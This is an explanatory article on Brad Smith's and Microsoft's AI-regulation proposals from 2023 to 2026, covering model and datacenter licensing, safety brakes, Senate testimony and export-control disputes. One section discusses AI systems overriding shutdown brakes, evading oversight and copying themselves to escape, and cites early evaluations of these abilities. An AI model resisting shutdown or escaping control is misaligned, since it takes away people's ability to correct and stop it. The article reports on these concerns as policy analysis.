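# Brad Smith and Microsoft on AI regulation, 2023 to 2026: licensing, competitiveness and the return to safety rules

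## The May 2023 blueprint: a licensing agency and safety brakes

Brad Smith is vice chair and president of Microsoft and its main spokesman on public policy. In May 2023 he asked the United States to create an agency that would have to approve the most powerful AI models before companies could release them. By 2025 he was speaking to Washington mainly about datacenters, worker skills, exports and competition with China, and in October 2026 he called for binding safety rules again. His 2023 proposal was more specific than the headlines suggested, and in places more tentative, which matters a good deal in judging whether he changed his mind.

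Smith, a lawyer, joined the Washington firm Covington & Burling in 1986 on condition that he could have a personal computer on his desk. By 2023, MeriTalk noted, he had spent two decades in Microsoft's top legal and regulatory posts. GeekWire reported that he had recently consulted Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who was working on his own AI framework.

Microsoft had a stake in nearly everything Smith wanted regulated. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Calls for a New US Agency and Licensing for AI* (2023) reported that the company had invested $10 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. CyberScoop's *Microsoft urges lawmakers to adopt new guidelines for responsible AI* reported that OpenAI had also received cloud computing credits and used them to train its GPT models. The newest of these, GPT-4, was a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data and suited to many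 uses. Microsoft sold access to it through its Azure cloud and was building OpenAI's technology into the Bing search engine and its office software.

Microsoft owned the hardware too. OpenAI's staff in San Francisco had developed GPT-4 on a supercomputer in a Microsoft datacenter west of Des Moines, Iowa. *Governing AI* (Smith, 2023), the policy paper that contains the blueprint, gives its size as more than 285,000 processor cores and more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips, all reserved for OpenAI. "The truth is we fit in at every layer," Smith said in a speech of the same name, which launched the paper in Washington on May 25, 2023.

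### Standards, registries and licenses

A government can put pressure on an AI developer in several ways, and people in the 2023 debate often didn't distinguish between them. One is a voluntary standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It describes good practice, and a company may follow all of it, part of it or none of it.

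Registration requires developers to inform the government about their models. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, wanted the government to gather basic information about large AI models through a simple process. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues later developed the idea into a central database to which developers would report qualifying models before public release. A developer can go ahead once it has reported a model, whereas under a licensing regime it has to wait for the regulator's approval, which may be refused.

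Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, distinguished licensing from ordinary enforcement by timing. An authority that can fine companies punishes a breach afterward, while a licensing authority acts beforehand, as regulators do with drugs, air travel and banking. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was one of the paper's many contributors, though according to a first-page note, contributors need not agree with all of it. The group thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk AI activities. They wrote that requiring it for the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

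A licensing regime would also take months, if not years, to establish, according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, because it requires a dedicated agency, clear eligibility criteria and standards for testing models before they reach the market.

### Altman's call, and Smith's answer to it

On May 16, 2023, nine days before Smith's speech, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called for AI licensing before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy had asked the witnesses which rules they would make. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman first proposed an agency that would license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licenses and enforce safety standards. He also proposed audits by independent experts and safety tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape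 "into the wild". Senator Lindsey Graham already favored licensing, saying that nobody can just go and build a nuclear power plant.

Altman attached a condition that later retellings tend to drop. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked what kind of scheme he had in mind, he answered that the license was not for what models could do at the time. He wanted it for systems on the way to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. (By May 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, he was back in the Senate warning against ill-considered rules that would slow American AI down.)

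Smith took up the call from Altman's testimony in a single sentence of his paper, writing for Microsoft that "we endorse that call and support the establishment of a new regulator" to implement the licensing regime and oversee it. He was blunter in the speech, where he said that "AI will require a license." But he was vaguer than Altman about when a license would be needed. His paper uses GPT-4 as its example of the class of model it wants licensed, but also says that the aim is not to regulate the existing "rich ecosystem" of models. This leaves unclear whether GPT-4 needed a license in 2023 or only its successors would.

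The rest of the industry was divided. IBM's witness at the Senate hearing, Christina Montgomery, did not want a new agency. CNN (2023) reported that IBM repeated this position in an op-ed on the day of Smith's speech, arguing that existing agencies should regulate AI because they understood their own sectors. A Google policy paper published the week before also relied on existing regulators. Of the options under discussion, Smith had picked the one that gave government the most power over a model before its release.

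### The five points

Smith's blueprint has five points: build on government safety frameworks such as NIST's; require safety brakes on AI that controls critical infrastructure; fit the law to the layers of the technology; promote transparency and open AI resources to academics and nonprofits; and form public-private partnerships to deal with the social problems AI brings. Under the first, Smith wanted President Biden to order vendors selling critical AI systems to the federal government to attest that they follow the NIST framework, which is otherwise voluntary. Under the fourth, he backed a public registry of high-risk AI systems that would let citizens look up where a system was in use and what its operators had done to make it safe.

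The second and third points hold the proposals that would have bound companies by law.

### Safety brakes

Smith uses "safety brake" to mean a mechanism that lets people slow, disengage or shut down an AI system. He took the idea from elevators. People in the 1850s were reluctant to ride in them, and Elisha Otis won them over at the New York World's Fair in 1854 by riding a platform above the crowd and cutting the cable, after which the brake stopped the platform from falling. Smith's other examples were household circuit breakers, which city codes require, and the emergency brakes on school buses. He argued that in each case society accepted a dangerous machine once there was a reliable way to stop it and a rule requiring the stopping device.

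He asked government to take four steps.

1. Define the class of high-risk AI systems that need brakes.
2. Require developers to build the brakes in by design.
3. Make sure that operators test and monitor the systems, so that people stay in control.
4. Allow AI that controls designated critical infrastructure to run only in a licensed AI datacenter, that is, a computing facility that a regulator has approved for the purpose.

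For the first step, Smith offered four criteria as a starting point for discussion. A high-risk system would make decisions or take actions that affect large networks, handle or direct physical inputs and outputs, operate with full or partial autonomy, and carry a significant risk of large-scale physical, economic or environmental harm. He wanted to exclude ordinary software. A power company's customer-service chatbot, for example, would not need a safety brake because it does not control infrastructure, even though it works in a critical sector.

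The list joins its four criteria with "and", which leaves odd gaps if a system has to meet all of them. Software that ran a national payments network on its own could do enormous economic damage, but it would seem not to qualify because it directs nothing physical, even though financial services is one of the sixteen sectors that the US government designates as critical. Smith presumably did not intend that, and a legislator would have had to fix it.

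Under the blueprint's engineering requirement, a system should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people must be able to disengage or deactivate it when it misbehaves. Smith wanted the system tested in the setting where it would be used, since testing the model alone is a poor guide to how it will behave at a water plant. He also wrote that it should be "provable" that humans remain in control at all times. This was very hard to prove for large neural networks in 2023, and the paper gives no method for doing so.

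### Licenses for models and datacenters

In his third point, Smith divided the technology into layers, roughly as an engineer would, and proposed different legal rules for each of the three most important layers.

The top layer consists of applications, the programs people use, such as ChatGPT or a bank's lending software. Smith wanted to regulate these mostly through existing law. Banks may not discriminate by race when they grant mortgages, for example, and he wrote that nobody would be able to plead "but Your Honor, a machine made me do it". Government agencies would need AI specialists so that the Food and Drug Administration, for instance, could judge the use of AI in a clinical trial.

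Smith wanted new law, licenses and the new agency to cover the two layers below applications, which are the models and, beneath them, the datacenters. The model license would apply only to what he called highly capable models, the few at or near the frontier of ability.

Smith proposed identifying these models in two stages. Government should begin with a threshold based on the amount of computation used to train a model, because compute is easy to measure. He called this an imperfect proxy that would not last, since better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less computation. The regulator should therefore move "in short order" to a threshold based on what a model can do in areas that matter to safety and security. He gave neither a compute figure nor a list of abilities, and offered Microsoft's expertise to help governments settle both.

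A developer cannot use a pure capability threshold to decide whether to notify the agency before a training run, because it learns what the model can do only after training. Smith wrote that Microsoft had sometimes discovered the outer bounds of a model's abilities only after releasing it to a limited set of users. A developer does know before training how much computation it is about to use. Anderljung and colleagues, facing the same problem, defined their class by what the models *could* turn out to do and suggested compute as a first filter. The move to capabilities would probably still have required some form of compute test.

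The license conditions would apply from before a model's training until after its release. A developer would notify the regulator before a large training run, comprehensively assess the model's risks by looking for dangerous or breakthrough abilities, and have experts inside and outside the company test it extensively for dangerous abilities before release, with several checkpoints along the way. How widely the developer could release the model would depend on the risk those tests found. The developer would keep monitoring the model after release, and in the speech Smith added a duty to report problems to the government. He also said that licensing had to move quickly to avoid slowing innovation.

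To enforce these rules, Smith proposed licensing datacenters. A finished model is a file, and he conceded that moving one across a border was "trivial", but a building with ten thousand specialized chips is much harder to hide. To get a license, a datacenter operator would have to meet requirements on cybersecurity, physical security, safety architecture and possibly export controls, the government's limits on sending technology abroad. Once licensed, it would have a continuing duty to protect the models from theft and attack, share threat intelligence with the developer and the regulator, help enforce export controls, and maintain its own safety brake for AI that runs critical infrastructure. Smith also floated a rule that any use of computing power large enough to suggest a big training run should be referred to the regulator for investigation.

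The paper is inconsistent about which datacenters would need licenses. In a heading, it calls for licensing those used for "testing or deployment" of highly capable models, but a chart a few pages earlier has "training and deployment". The difference matters because datacenters give a regulator the most leverage during training, since, as Smith explained, running a finished model does not take the same highly specialized facility as building one.

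Smith modeled the datacenter duties on banking's "Know Your Customer" rules, which require banks to verify their clients' identities and watch for suspicious transactions. He extended the idea to KY3C: know your cloud, your customers and your content. The developer of a powerful model would have to know which cloud the model runs on and run it only in a licensed AI datacenter. Whichever company dealt directly with the customer would have to know who was using the model, at least for sensitive uses. The third part, which has little to do with banking, would require companies to label AI-made video and audio so that the public could recognize it.

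Kahn (2023), in *Microsoft*, a report for Fortune, pointed out that KY3C would not fit open-source developers, who cannot know their customers because anyone can download their models and use them for almost anything. Kahn also mentioned a startup, Together, that proposed to train large models on spare computing capacity, including people's laptops, which would bypass licensed datacenters. Some critics already feared regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Smith replied that a developer would have several licensed clouds to choose from, and that any company, including a power utility, could qualify to run its own.

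### An illustration: AI on the electricity grid

Suppose a developer trains a highly capable model, a utility wants to use it to balance supply and demand across a regional grid, and a cloud company will run it.

The developer needs the model license. It must notify the new agency before the training run, and it cannot release the model until the agency is satisfied with the assessments and tests. The cloud company needs a datacenter license, both because it hosts a highly capable model and because that model will control critical infrastructure. The utility doesn't need a license just to use the model, but it must test and monitor the whole system, including the brakes, as it will run on the grid. It must also keep following the electricity laws that already applied to it. If it runs the model in its own building, it needs the datacenter license itself.

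The utility's operators can then slow the model or switch it off from the control room. If their brake fails, the cloud company can do the same from the datacenter. In this design, the agency works through the licenses and has no switch of its own.

If the utility chose a small, older model that fell below the threshold, the developer would no longer need a license. The brakes and the licensed datacenter would still be compulsory, because those requirements depend on what the AI controls rather than on how capable it is. Smith did not say whose decision would stand if the utility wanted the model on and the cloud company wanted it off, or who would balance the grid in the minutes after either of them applied the brake. He expected the operator, the cloud company and the regulators to coordinate closely.

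### Could the AI work around the brake?

Smith himself raised the obvious objection that AI systems, if they become more capable than people, could override the brakes or predict how humans will respond and plan around it. This problem doesn't arise with elevator brakes, because a falling elevator doesn't try to defeat them.

His answer rested on tests from early 2023. The Alignment Research Center, an outside research group, had tested whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's model Claude could evade human oversight and become hard to shut down, and had concluded that neither was capable enough. The incidents with AI agents in 2026 have since made that finding outdated. Even in 2023 it answered only part of the objection, which concerned later systems. Smith more or less conceded this, immediately adding that the tests had to continue and that this was "precisely why" highly capable models needed rules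 of their own.

The safety brakes depend on the licenses. A second switch in the datacenter helps when the utility's controls fail, but it does little against a model that has copied itself to another datacenter, an ability Altman wanted models tested for. Pre-release evaluation would have to identify such a model before anyone connected it to a grid. A country that adopted Smith's second point, the brakes, without his third, the licenses, would have little protection against a model that resisted being shut down.

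### From Washington to Brussels

China came up on the first day. CyberScoop reported that after the speech, Representative Ritchie Torres asked how lawmakers could slow AI down and regulate it while keeping an advantage over China. Smith said part of the solution was to build partnerships with other countries toward a global framework for responsible AI, and he urged Congress not to fall behind America's allies.

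A month later he took the blueprint to Europe, where the European Union was finishing its AI Act. In *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, Smith (2023) proposed that the G7 group of large democracies put safety brakes, licensing for highly capable models and duties for datacenter operators into a voluntary code, which each country would then write into its own system. Much of the text repeats the May paper word for word, but where he had written in Washington that powerful models would require "new regulations and licensing", he wrote only "new regulations" for Brussels and mentioned licensing further down, as part of the voluntary code.

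## The September 2023 Senate hearing and the case against licensing

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, turned the licensing idea into a proposal for Congress. They led the Judiciary subcommittee that had heard Altman in May. Their framework for an AI law was announced on September 8, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), and Smith testified on it under oath four days later.

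The framework was an outline, not a bill. Under the text Senator Blumenthal's office released, companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a license, a developer would need programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might share its enforcement powers. The senators didn't specify when the body could reject an applicant.

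The outline would also let people harmed by AI sue the companies responsible, and Congress would make clear that Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI. The senators also wanted export controls on advanced models and chips, disclosure of training data and known limitations, and strict limits on generative AI involving children.

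### What Smith endorsed

In his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) said that Microsoft fully supported the framework's central idea, a licensing regime under an independent body, with rules that varied by risk. He agreed that both the developers of AI and the companies that deploy it should be responsible for its safety, and he thought Congress should replace Section 230 with something better suited to AI. He also repeated his call for licensed datacenters, which the framework did not mention.

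Smith was more careful about scope and detail. The senators had named GPT-4 as a model that would need a license, whereas Smith wanted licenses for a "discrete class" of frontier models and wrote that most AI models needed no new legislation. He thought it appropriate for Congress "to consider" a licensing law. He now called his KY3C duties "worth considering" and said the effect on open-source models needed more thought. In May he had based the requirement for safety brakes on what an AI system controlled. He now suggested that regulators could start with highly capable systems, so a utility running a small, older model might not need safety brakes at first.

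Smith and the senators meant somewhat different things by "safety brakes." In the framework, the term included telling people when AI was making decisions about them and giving them a right to human review, while Smith meant a way to shut the system down. He praised the senators for recognizing the need for brakes and did not mention the difference. He also did not comment on private lawsuits or state enforcement, two of the provisions most likely to cost Microsoft money. The only addition he requested was a push to use AI in government services.

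### The driver's license and the airplane

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), the official record of the hearing, records Smith calling a licensing regime "indispensable" in certain high-risk scenarios, though not sufficient for every issue. He compared it to a driver's license, which a person must have before taking a car on the road. Other agencies would keep their existing roles. The Food and Drug Administration, for instance, would still approve new drugs.

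Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked Smith whether Microsoft would need a license to put a GPT model into its Office software, or whether the model would need one before its developer could offer it to Microsoft. Smith said it was more the latter. He compared the process to the Federal Aviation Administration certifying a Boeing plane as safe before Boeing can sell it to United Airlines, and said a future "GPT-12" could go through something similar before its release. The license would mostly cover deployment, he said, although developers might also have to tell the authority when a training run began and ended.

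The comparison makes the order of events clear, but it overstates how well AI can be tested. Smith had acknowledged in May that a model's abilities sometimes come to light only once people use it, and a certificate issued before release can't cover those abilities. Aviation certification is also imperfect. Blumenthal cited the Boeing 737 MAX as a case in which other countries looked to the United States to approve a redesign, but the FAA had also certified the original design before two of the planes crashed.

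### Hawley and the 13-year-olds

Hawley was more interested in a product Microsoft had already released, the Bing chatbot. He asked how old a child had to be to use it, and Smith, who wasn't sure, accepted Hawley's figure of 13. Hawley wanted Smith to raise the age and commit to verifying it. He brought up a New York Times columnist whom the chatbot had urged to leave his wife, asked what it might say to a child, and told Smith, "I don't want 13-year-olds to be your guinea pig."

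Smith refused to make the commitment on the spot. He said the columnist had spent two hours trying to break a system then open to only 20,000 people, and that Microsoft had fixed the problem the next day. He didn't want to deny an eighth grader help with algebra. He also said that technology "does require real users", which was what Hawley was complaining about. When Hawley asked why parents should trust Microsoft, Smith replied that he wasn't asking for trust and that this was the reason for a licensing obligation, but Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed.

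The criticism was fair, because Microsoft could have raised the minimum age that afternoon without help from Congress. In written answers after the hearing, Microsoft (2023) defended 13 as a balance between the benefits to young people and their safety, and said that its accounts for younger children could not use the full chatbot. It described an age gate but no routine check that a child had entered a true age. Microsoft also qualified Smith's earlier statement that he didn't believe a Microsoft engineer in China could see an American child's chats. It wrote that engineers outside the United States could, when their work required it, obtain chat data that carried no names or other account details.

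### The printing press

Smith's testimony also included an argument about adoption that people tend to associate with his later speeches. He wrote that countries that lead in adopting a new technology often fare best, sometimes better than more inventive countries. His example was the printing press, which a German invented in the 1400s but the Dutch and the English were the first to truly embrace. By 1500, people in the Netherlands were reading more books per head than anyone else. He thought it "no coincidence" that both countries soon led in commerce.

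This is weak historical evidence, since rich trading towns could also afford more books. But Smith had already made an early version of his 2025 case for the worldwide adoption of American AI in the same document where he asked for licenses. In 2023 he was writing about adoption within a country and used it to support regulation, reasoning that people could use AI more widely if the companies deploying it were accountable for it.

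### Where to draw the line

None of the three witnesses opposed licensing altogether. Bill Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, came closest to doing so. His written statement, *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA* (2023), said that AI services in high-risk sectors "should" be subject to licensing, but he told the senators only that they "could" be when necessary.

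To carry out Smith's plan, legislators would first have to define which models needed a license. Ossoff asked whether the test should cover the most powerful models at a given moment or any model above a fixed level of capability or power. Smith said that people in industry, government and academia were still working on that, then complicated the question with an example. He said GPT-4 might do 10,000 things well and would be fairly easy to regulate because there were only a handful of models like it. But an academic might use fewer chips and less data to build an open-source model that did only four things well, and someone might use it to create the next pandemic virus.

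A compute threshold would miss that model. A capability threshold would catch it only if somebody tested small models too, which would burden the small developers Smith wanted to spare.

Dally proposed basing regulation on how a model is used instead. A model that determines a medical procedure can do great harm, while one that controls a building's temperature can at worst waste power and make people uncomfortable. Legislators would find such a rule easier to write because regulators already oversee medicine. But it wouldn't stop Smith's virus model, which would be dangerous in the hands of someone who had no intention of seeking a regulator's approval.

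Others thought Congress wasn't ready. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology noted that licensing would require definitions first. In May, Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* had already said that Altman's licensing proposal wasn't "ready for prime time". Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told the hearing that senators were not nearly ready to draft a bill that looked as if "somebody designed it on purpose". He preferred to start by requiring that consumers be told when a machine had generated content and who owned the machine.

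### Getting around the license

Licensing also works only if developers can't easily avoid it. Dally said that the parameters of most models, even very large ones, would fit on a big USB drive, and that people could train models in a datacenter anywhere in the world. If American rules made it too hard to create models at home, he said, developers would create them abroad. He thought government could effectively regulate the use of models but not their creation. He also denied that any country or company controlled a "chokepoint" in AI, because buyers who couldn't get American chips would buy others, and programmers would write software for those instead.

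Dally had a commercial reason to say this, because NVIDIA sold the chips in question and the Biden administration had restricted some chip sales to China the previous October. Smith had already conceded in May that finished models are easy to move, which is why his plan relied on licensed datacenters.

Smith answered with the example of banking, where "Know Your Customer" rules had done a lot of good for thirty years without being perfect. He expected like-minded governments to coordinate before any global system emerged, and he wanted export controls that covered chips, cloud services and models together. He also rejected the argument that if an American company refused a sale, a rival would make it. He told the senators that if Microsoft lost business because it wouldn't let customers abuse people's rights, that was "the best reason in the world to lose some business."

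### Small firms and open models

A license costs money to obtain, and a large company can spread the cost more easily. After the hearing, GeekWire suggested to Smith that only a certain number of companies would have the lawyers and money to get one. He agreed that this was critical. He said that a regime open in effect to only a few companies "would be a huge step backwards", and that he would not require a license for everything. Dally wanted startups regulated like any other business, and AI tools kept out of "the hands of a few powerful firms".

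Smith had said in May that firms other than the large cloud companies could qualify for a datacenter license. That answers the charge that the license would be reserved for Microsoft and its main rivals. It does less to address the concern about cost, since many eligible firms could not afford to build such a datacenter.

Smith told Ossoff that Microsoft was trying to build safety controls for open-source developers into its datacenters, so that open models could run there without causing harm. These controls would not affect a copy that someone downloaded and ran elsewhere.

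### Regulatory capture

The suspicion of regulatory capture arises because Microsoft stood to gain from the rules it was asking for. KUOW's *‘I don’t want 13 year olds to be your guinea pig.’*, a Seattle public radio report on the hearing, noted that Microsoft already followed rules of its own, which could put it at a disadvantage against competitors that had none. A federal law would bind them all. That gives Microsoft a motive to support regulation, but it doesn't show that the rules would be bad.

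The third witness was Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. In his written statement, *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2023), he argued that industry had routinely turned the audits and assessments in privacy law into "a managerial box-checking exercise" that protected its business models. On this account, a company can weaken regulation without controlling the regulator if it can reduce compliance to paperwork.

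Blumenthal and Hawley had anticipated some of this, and their framework would have put the oversight body's staff under strong conflict-of-interest rules. Smith wanted the agency to be independent and its oversight "real and effective", yet he listed industry standards as the first requirement for certification. Conflict-of-interest rules can stop a regulator's employee from seeking a job at Microsoft, but they don't help an agency that has to learn from Microsoft how to design a good test.

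### Licensing as a half measure

Hartzog's larger objection was that such rules would do too little. He called audits, certifications, transparency requirements and ethical principles "half measures", necessary but not sufficient, because they leave companies' financial incentives unchanged and give the public the impression that lawmakers have dealt with the problem.

Hartzog left licensing off that list and supported it as a way to make companies justify their systems before entering the market, provided that Congress added strong liability and duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality toward the people affected. A duty of loyalty would bar a company from serving itself at the expense of people who depend on its system. He also wanted outright bans on practices such as emotion recognition, predictive policing and social scoring.

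The framework listed facial recognition as a high-risk use for which a developer would need a license, but Hartzog thought face surveillance could never be deployed safely. He feared that lawmakers who went straight to guardrails would never ask whether a system should exist.

Smith told the senators that Hartzog was right and that this was not a time for half measures. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked what a half measure was, he said that people would have to define it but could surely agree that half measures weren't good enough. The agreement had little substance because Smith did not take up the duty of loyalty or Hartzog's list of bans.

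### What became of the framework

Blumenthal opened the hearing by saying that regulation would come and the only question was how soon and what kind. He hoped for legislation by the end of 2023. Smith was more cautious. He told GeekWire that some legislation might start to move in 2024 and that the executive branch would act faster.

The framework did not become law. A year later, AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, still listed it as proposed in its entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. The subcommittee was still gathering evidence on September 17, 2024, when it heard from witnesses including former employees of OpenAI and Google, according to Tech Policy Press.

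In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal tried again with a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, the bill would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems for testing before deployment and would penalize those who didn't. The tests would assess whether people could turn the systems into weapons or lose control of them. The Department of Energy would gather data that Congress could later use to design a fuller system of oversight.

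## 2024 and 2025: infrastructure, exports and competition with China

On November 1, 2024, four days before the presidential election, Smith signed *AI for startups* (Nadella, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a statement with a very different tone from his 2023 testimony. His co-signers were Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm had published a policy agenda on behalf of startups that summer. They wrote that government should regulate AI only if the benefits outweigh the costs, and should count unnecessary bureaucratic burdens on startups among those costs. They wanted laws to focus on how people apply and misuse AI, protect open-source models, and avoid adding barriers for new companies.

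The four men did not mention licenses, safety brakes or a new agency. That omission means little, since a joint statement includes only what all its signatories accept, and they acknowledged that their two firms might not agree on everything. It is more telling that they wrote that developers should be free to choose how to distribute and sell their models, because under Smith's 2023 plan the results of safety tests would have determined how widely a developer could release a highly capable model. Their focus on misuse also resembles the approach NVIDIA's Bill Dally had offered the Senate as an alternative to controlling the creation of models.

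### The electricity of the age

Smith set out his own priorities on January 3, 2025, which GeekWire noted was the first day of the new Congress and about two weeks before Donald Trump's second term began. In Microsoft's *The golden opportunity for American AI* (2025), he called AI "the electricity of our age". He meant that AI was a general-purpose technology, the economists' term for an invention that raises productivity across the economy, like electricity or computer chips.

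Microsoft expected to spend about $80 billion on AI datacenters in its 2025 fiscal year, more than half of it in the United States. Smith asked the government to increase funding for basic research, particularly through the National Science Foundation, because academics make discoveries that companies later turn into products. He also wanted a national effort to teach AI skills, citing the apprenticeships that spread ironworking in Britain and the American land-grant colleges that trained the engineers who spread machine tools. Microsoft planned to train 2.5 million Americans in 2025.

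His third priority was exports. Smith argued that a country that builds on one supplier's AI platform will probably keep relying on it, which gives the first supplier a lasting advantage. He reported early signs that China was offering developing countries subsidized chips and promising to build datacenters for them. Microsoft had announced plans to invest more than $35 billion in 14 countries within three years, and he thought American private investment could exceed Chinese subsidies if the US government let companies move quickly.

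Smith's main example, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker Huawei, doesn't fit very well with his argument that the first mover wins. By his own account, American and European firms entered the market first and set the international standards. Huawei arrived later, helped by state subsidies, and overtook them across much of the developing world. This is a reason to worry about China, but it suggests that low prices can beat an early lead.

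Near the end, Smith warned that the country "cannot afford to slow its own private sector with heavy-handed regulations", but he did not name a specific one. In the next sentence he called for a "pragmatic" export control policy instead, so he may have been thinking at least as much about limits on selling chips abroad as about safety rules for models.

Smith did not use the words "license" or "brake" in the post, and he mentioned only existing agencies. He used "safety" once, in the phrase "digital safety", while arguing that American AI is more trustworthy than most Chinese products. He also praised regulatory cooperation among democracies and encouraged Trump to build on work in the G7, which Smith had asked in 2023 to adopt a code that included licensing. This time he did not say what the cooperation should require.

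### The AI Diffusion Rule

Ten days later the outgoing Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule. Smith complained that the rule would hold back diffusion, by which he meant the spread and adoption of a technology.

The rule required a license to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. It also required a license to export the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Smith had proposed a similar compute threshold in 2023 without giving a figure, but this one applied only to exports, so a developer could still release a model domestically without a license.

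The administration sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy chips with few restrictions, while China and other adversaries could buy none. Most countries were in the middle tier, and each could import computing power equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Companies that passed strict vetting could get more. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, officials could not track every chip, so they used the caps to try to reduce the spare computing power around the world that might reach China.

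Smith responded on February 27 in Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*. He wanted the administration to remove the caps and stop placing friendly countries in the second tier, which included Switzerland, Poland, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). He argued that customers who weren't sure of getting enough computing power in five years would look for another supplier, most obviously China.

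Semafor's *Microsoft calls US chip curbs a ‘strategic misstep’ in global AI race* (2025) correctly reported this as a call to loosen the export curbs, but Smith also wanted to keep some of them. He supported the requirement that advanced chips go only to certified, secure datacenters, whose operators would have to prevent anyone from diverting the chips to China and stop adversaries from using advanced AI services. He asked for more resources for the Commerce Department so that it could approve exports faster and enforce the rule better.

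These provisions resemble the licensed AI datacenter in Smith's 2023 blueprint. But the blueprint also included duties concerning the AI itself, such as a safety brake for systems that run critical infrastructure, and it would have applied to Microsoft's datacenters in Iowa as well as those in Warsaw. In 2025 Smith was defending the security part of the idea, mainly for datacenters abroad.

On May 13, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department dropped the AI diffusion rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Smith had made both complaints, but so had many others. The leading Republican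 and Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee had jointly opposed the rule before it was issued.

The department also went further than he had asked by telling its officials not to enforce any of the rule, including the security standards he wanted to keep. It promised a replacement later. Exporters were then unsure whether some older chip restrictions still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reported new guidance on that question more than a year afterward.

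### The May 2025 hearing

Smith testified before the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8, alongside Sam Altman and the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the datacenter company CoreWeave. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who wanted as little AI regulation as possible, chaired the hearing. In his written testimony, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Smith asked Congress to speed up federal permits, modernize a 50-year-old electricity system, fund research, and give AI developers access to government data. He estimated that the country would have to recruit and train half a million new electricians over the next decade. When Senator Tim Sheehy asked him to say in five words what he needed from government, Smith said "More electricians" and "Broader AI education".

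In his requests on permits, Smith told the senators that Microsoft could usually get state and local permits in six to nine months, but that a federal wetlands permit from the Army Corps of Engineers took 18 to 24 months.

When asked who was winning the AI race, Smith put the United States narrowly ahead and said the main factor would be "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world". By his figures, 18 percent of people live in China, 4 percent in the United States and 78 percent elsewhere. In 2023 he had used the history of the printing press to make a related point about adoption, but he was also calling for licensing.

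Smith's written testimony uses the word "license" only in a passage about governments using AI to make it easier to renew a driver's license. Two years earlier, he had compared an AI license to a driver's license. The only agency he now wanted to designate was a lead agency for construction permits. He didn't mention safety brakes or use the word "safety" at all. He wrote that other countries would use American AI only if they trusted it, so companies had to develop and deploy it responsibly.

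### What Smith said about rules

Smith's answers at the hearing varied from one question to the next. Tech Policy Press summed up the hearing as four executives urging lawmakers to take a hands-off approach, which describes Altman better than Smith.

Smith disagreed with Altman on federal standards. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked whether the country needed NIST to set them. According to the committee's official record, *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), Altman answered "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful" and Smith answered "Yes". Smith added that NIST adopts standards but doesn't necessarily create them first. He later told Senator Todd Young that most large American companies now followed Europe's privacy law because the United States had never passed a national one. He said that to have influence abroad, "You must do something",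 and suggested starting with the light approach that Cruz favored.

Cruz asked how much harm a "heavy-handed prior approval" process would do, citing SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024. Altman said such a process would be "disastrous". Smith agreed, saying the country had to be "very careful not to have these pre-approval requirements", whether federal or state, because they would slow innovation.

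This is the hardest of his 2025 statements to reconcile with the licensing proposal, since a license is a pre-approval requirement. It was a brief reply to a leading question, and Smith might say he objected only to heavy-handed pre-approval. But he made no exception for highly capable models, the only ones he had ever wanted licensed.

At the end of the hearing, Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support a ten-year pause on comprehensive state AI regulation, or some other way for federal law to override the states. Altman wanted a single, light-touch federal approach. Smith said that letting the federal government lead, "especially in the areas around product safety and pre-release reviews", would help the industry grow. He thus assumed that the federal government would review AI products before release, although he had warned against pre-approval earlier in the hearing.

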